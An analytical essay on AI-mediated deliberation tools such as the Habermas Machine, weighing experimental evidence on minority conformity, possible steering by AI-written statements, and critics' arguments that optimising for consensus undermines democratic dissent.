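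Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They distilled the opinions of 100 people into five statements, recruited another 100 US residents and matched each statement to 20 of them. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. These are people's own ratings, unlike Blair and Larson's figures. But the participants only had to recognise their own view in a statement, which is easier than endorsing a text written for people who disagree with them.

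Slates also have practical problems. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) observe that their improved method often produces several statements covering similar opinions, which leaves less room for other views. A slate also leaves the group without a common position, so it is better suited to reporting what people think than to deciding what to do.

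### Who changed their minds

The evidence on homogenisation comes from the developers' own experiments. In the three main cohorts, 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues conclude that minority positions could still flourish, although opinion shifted towards the majority overall.

The raw figures understate the asymmetry. Majorities had more members who could switch, so if everyone were equally likely to change sides, minorities should have grown more often. Opinion minorities averaged 29% of a divided group. Taking the midpoints of the two ranges and treating each change as one person crossing over, a minority member was about three times as likely to switch as a majority member:

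$$
\frac{30.5/29}{23/71}\approx 3.2 .
$$

This estimate is rough, because neutral participants could also move and more than one person could switch in a round. Still, careless or random answers would have pushed the figures the other way, towards larger minorities.

This is a problem if dissenters gave way because they read what the group thought, since the Habermas Machine would then have worn them down. If they changed their minds because they heard better reasons, the deliberation worked as its defenders hope.

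Tessler and colleagues have some evidence against simple conformity. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge, although they could see how many disagreed with them. Groups that saw a larger share of majority-leaning statements also did not move further towards the majority. The estimated effect was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one. The researchers classified the statements with the position score, a rough measure that would tend to hide a real relationship. They infer that people were moved by the content of the statements rather than by mere exposure to the majority view. But a statement's content includes both its arguments and the information that the group agrees with them.

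The virtual citizens' assembly provides better evidence of persuasion. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population and had every small group discuss the same nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the statistical evidence for the second shift was weaker. If people had merely followed the majority in their group, views that began below half should usually have lost support, unless many of the other participants were neutral. Both views gained support, so something else, such as good arguments or a slant in the texts, probably influenced people on those questions. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements predicted the shifts.

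An experiment could test whether dissenters are persuaded by the arguments or are conforming to the group. Some participants would read a text presented as the group's statement, and others would read the same text presented as one person's essay. If dissenters changed their views only in the first case, the label would be causing the change. Researchers could also give people the group's conclusion without its reasons, or ask them a month later whether they still held their new view and why. As an easier first step, researchers could use the public data from 2024 to check whether dissenters switched more often when the revised statement addressed their critique than when it did not.

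## The case that agreement is the wrong goal: steering and democratic legitimacy

Even when arguments change a dissenter's mind, the dissenter reads them in texts that an AI wrote. If those texts lean one way, they could steer both the majority and the minority without anyone noticing. Some critics go further and object to pursuing agreement at all, regardless of how the texts lean.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

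In the developers' data, the virtual citizens' assembly is the best place to look for steering because all its groups discussed the same questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 members to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023. Unlike ordinary assemblies, this one did not hear from experts, so whatever participants learned during the sessions came mainly from the machine's drafts.

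Opinion shifted on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

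Tessler and colleagues tested whether a slant in the texts caused these shifts. They calculated the share of each group's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups that saw more of these statements had more members move towards agreement. The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.15, so the link was not statistically significant. They state in the paper's one-page summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

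That is too strong, because the 95% range for the slope runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both measures are plain proportions, a slope of 0.25 means that the share of members moving towards agreement would be 25 percentage points higher in a group that saw only agree-leaning statements than in a group that saw none. For comparison, support for easier asylum rose by 12 points. The test is therefore compatible with both no steering and enough steering to matter.

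It could also miss a real slant, since it relies on the same rough position score as the earlier conformity test. Even a statement exactly at the group's median can give one side the better arguments. Finally, there was no comparison assembly without the AI, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved if people had only thought about the questions.

### Steering with real money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups with and without an AI. The team, also at Google DeepMind, had 879 people in groups of three divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three charities, chatted online for five minutes, then privately split it again. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more influence over the real donations.

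The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675, tested one model under two sets of instructions and compared each with having no facilitator. Under one set, the model mainly summarised the discussion, and under the other it looked for problems such as premature agreement and responded with questions and prompts.

Neither version significantly increased agreement, which had little room to rise because the median group scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. But the facilitators changed where the money went, an effect that measuring only agreement would have missed. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Three charities split each budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth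 of that.

The transcripts suggest a mechanism. Facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. If two people want to give a charity about 30% and the third wants to give it 5%, 5% looks like a serious option once the AI has listed all the proposals, and it becomes a reference point for the bargaining. The outlying view gains influence instead of being erased. That could help a minority, but only if the AI happens to repeat its proposal. The team did not test this explanation by running a version in which facilitators avoided restating outliers.

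Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and they mentioned inclusiveness 196 times in their explanations across the two versions. Yet messages were spread about as unequally among participants as without the AI, and people sent slightly fewer overall. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The illusion did not appear in the ratings after each round, when people felt no more heard with the AI (4.4 out of 5) than without it (4.5). Message counts are also a narrow measure of inclusion, since a person can change the outcome with a single message.

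The researchers describe their steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, some differences will appear by chance, though the result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, and a human might also repeat unusual figures. The Habermas Machine also works differently, since it drafts from private opinions and lets people vote on the drafts. The experiment is good evidence that an AI mediator can shift a decision while agreement stays the same, but it cannot establish that the Habermas Machine does so.

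Participants can also steer the outcome. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their views sincerely, and they say some might learn to manipulate it after repeated use. Rankings limit what people gain by exaggerating a vote, but the system predicts most votes from written opinions, which people can also exaggerate.

Suppose a group statement's position is the average of five members' positions, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree). A member at 0.2 who writes as if at 0 moves the statement by 0.04, about as far as the critique round moved it in the earlier worked example. Paid volunteers had little reason to exaggerate like this because the result didn't affect them, but residents deciding where to put a new road would have more.

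### Why agreement might be the wrong aim

Suppose auditors could prove that every draft was neutral and every opinion sincere. Several critics would still object to the Habermas Machine. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deliberation should help people form their preferences, and not merely combine the ones they already have.
2. People do this by giving reasons to one another and answering objections.
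3. A good deliberation may end in disagreement, and its result must stay open to challenge.
4. The Habermas Machine collects opinions in private and searches for a text that people will endorse.
5. Its statements therefore lack the authority that deliberation is supposed to give.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He argues that the system treats preferences as something people bring to the process, and that it reduces participants to writing opinions and evaluating statements. Taken literally, the first claim doesn't fit the data, because many participants changed their minds. He attributes such changes to reading a text that an algorithm predicted people would accept, rather than to argument between equals.

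This understates what the texts offer, since they often contain other participants' reasons. But a dissenter cannot ask other participants what they meant or press them for an answer. The dissenter's critique goes to the model, and nobody in the majority has to respond to it. This is a loss for a minority, because a majority that can outvote an objection may still be embarrassed to leave it unanswered.

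The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra focuses on the loss of human contact in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). He imagines people in separate pods, each talking only to the machine, and argues that this avoids the friction through which people learn what others value. The 2024 Habermas Machine study is fairly open to this criticism because it measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect the people they disagreed with. Sætra also worries that people who see AI text as neutral will examine it less critically, which would make steering harder to notice.

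The dispute over the third premise is partly about Habermas, whom the developers cite for the idea that ideal deliberation leads to agreement. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas requires people to be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but does not require them to reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández adds that people should be able to challenge everything, including the procedure itself, whereas the Habermas Machine always returns a winning statement and cannot report that the two sides are irreconcilable.

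He is probably right about Habermas, but a badly chosen name does not make a system unfair. The missing outcome is more serious, because participants can give the winning statement a low rating and a reader who sees only the statement won't know.

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants did not choose the questions. He concedes that this was a feature of the experiments and that groups could bring their own questions.

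### Keeping the losers in politics

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises an argument by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that technological fixes depoliticise democracy. On this view, they turn conflicts of interest into problems of procedure and bypass the parties, unions and movements that connect citizens to power.

Under the developers' plan for virtual tables, the 200 people who share a minority view would sit two to a table, so each would see at most one ally. A union or campaign group would introduce them to one another, but the privacy that protects shy dissenters at the tables also keeps them from organising.

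*Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers's 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If so, politics cannot resolve every disagreement, and democracy's achievement is that it "institutionalizes losing". Opposition parties, courts and minority protections let the losers keep objecting and perhaps win later. Wichers argues that people who lose out under an algorithm have no such standing, and that the developers chose agreement as the goal before anyone took part. In her view, better training or a better objective cannot fix this, because any system that optimises for consensus will give too little weight to dissent.

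Her contrasting example is Team Mirai, a Japanese party that used a chatbot to answer more than 38,000 questions from voters and collect over 6,000 suggestions. The party then chose which concerns to represent and defended its choices in an election, where voters who disliked them could vote against it. It won 11 seats.

The contrast lies more in how people use the two systems than in how the systems work. No government has to obey a group statement, and a council could debate one as it would a petition. Every procedure, including majority voting, also settles something in advance. But a group statement, unlike a vote of 60 to 40, leaves no public record that 40 people lost. This makes it easier for an official to present the statement as everyone's view, as the 2022 team warned.

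### Who would take part

People who distrust the process may never join it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults. Each read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three as done by AI and three by humans. People were less willing to take part when told AI did the task. They also expected a lower-quality deliberation, on a measure that included whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

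The effect depended on attitudes to AI, with people reacting more favourably to its use if they saw more benefits in it and less favourably if they saw more risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation that does not follow the familiar ones of education or social background. If people who are wary of AI stay away, their views will be missing from the opinions used to write the first draft, and no voting rule can add them later.

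However, the respondents were judging descriptions, while the people in the charity experiment had used an AI facilitator and liked it. Those participants came from an online research platform and may have been unusually comfortable with technology. Trying such a system might reduce distrust, but not among people who refuse the invitation.

### The developers' reply

Tessler, Evans and colleagues first published their defence in August 2025, two months before Palomo Hernández's article, so they were answering this kind of criticism rather than his text. They define common ground as what people accept for the sake of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore include points on which the group disagrees as well as points on which it agrees. People might also accept a result because the process was fair, even if they dislike its content. The outputs are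 proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, and the developers do not intend them to be binding policy.

They also point to surveys from the 2024 experiments, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The distinction between a proposal and a decision is a good answer to the claim that the machine replaces politics. The point about recording disagreement is weaker, because Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves describe the 2024 statements as mostly expressing shared values in the form "We believe". Such a system could write a text that sets out a disagreement, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well it would do so. The survey answers are reassuring about open pressure, but people do not feel pressured by steering they have not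 noticed. The answers, as reported, also do not separate the minority from the majority.

### What a redesign could change

Recording dissent is the easiest improvement. Zaghouani proposes that every statement include at least one minority critique and a line naming the conflicts that remain. The system would choose between drafts with a score that does not depend on agreement alone:

$$
\text{score}(s)=\alpha\,\text{Endorse}(s)+\beta\,\text{Cov}(s)+\gamma\,\text{Div}(s)-\delta\,\text{Era}(s)
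$$

Here $\text{Endorse}$ is the expected endorsement of statement $s$, $\text{Cov}$ and $\text{Div}$ are how well the statement covers the main and minority clusters of opinion, respectively, and $\text{Era}$ is a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before the deliberation begins. This partly answers Wichers, because participants would help decide how heavily agreement should count.

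The plan measures coverage by how similar the text is to what people wrote, so "We reject the fear that small shops will close" might mistakenly count as covering that fear. Zaghouani's other safeguards could catch this error. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for people from small clusters, and humans would have to ratify the final text. To trace a clause to its source, the system would rewrite the text without a given contribution and compare the two versions. Zaghouani presents the plan as a blueprint for testing, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

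An independent public body could also run the system, let participants set the questions, and publish every draft and ranking. This would not remove any slant in the underlying model, but it would let outsiders look for one.

A system can also keep its result open to revision, but one attempt at this made users' opinions sound more alike. On *Habermolt*, AI agents deliberate for their users, who can edit their agent's contributions at any time, and each edit triggers a new count. But the users are usually absent. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The interview figure rests on only 33 opinions, but a system that makes its users sound alike protects unusual views poorly.

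Letting people talk to one another would address much of Palomo Hernández's and Sætra's objection. A human facilitator could use the machine's draft to start a conversation, as the developers themselves suggest. But confident speakers would then regain their advantage, and the process would again take more of everyone's time. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) accept some of these drawbacks. They argue that AI should make information easier to get but should not shorten the work of understanding other people, and that language models should not be closely involved in formal decisions.

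The standing that Wichers wants for the losers depends on the institution that receives the text, so no change to the software can give it to them. If a council publishes a group statement with its dissents and then holds a vote, the losers can still campaign and win next time. But if the council cites the statement as proof that the public agrees, they have to show that some people disagree before they can argue their case.
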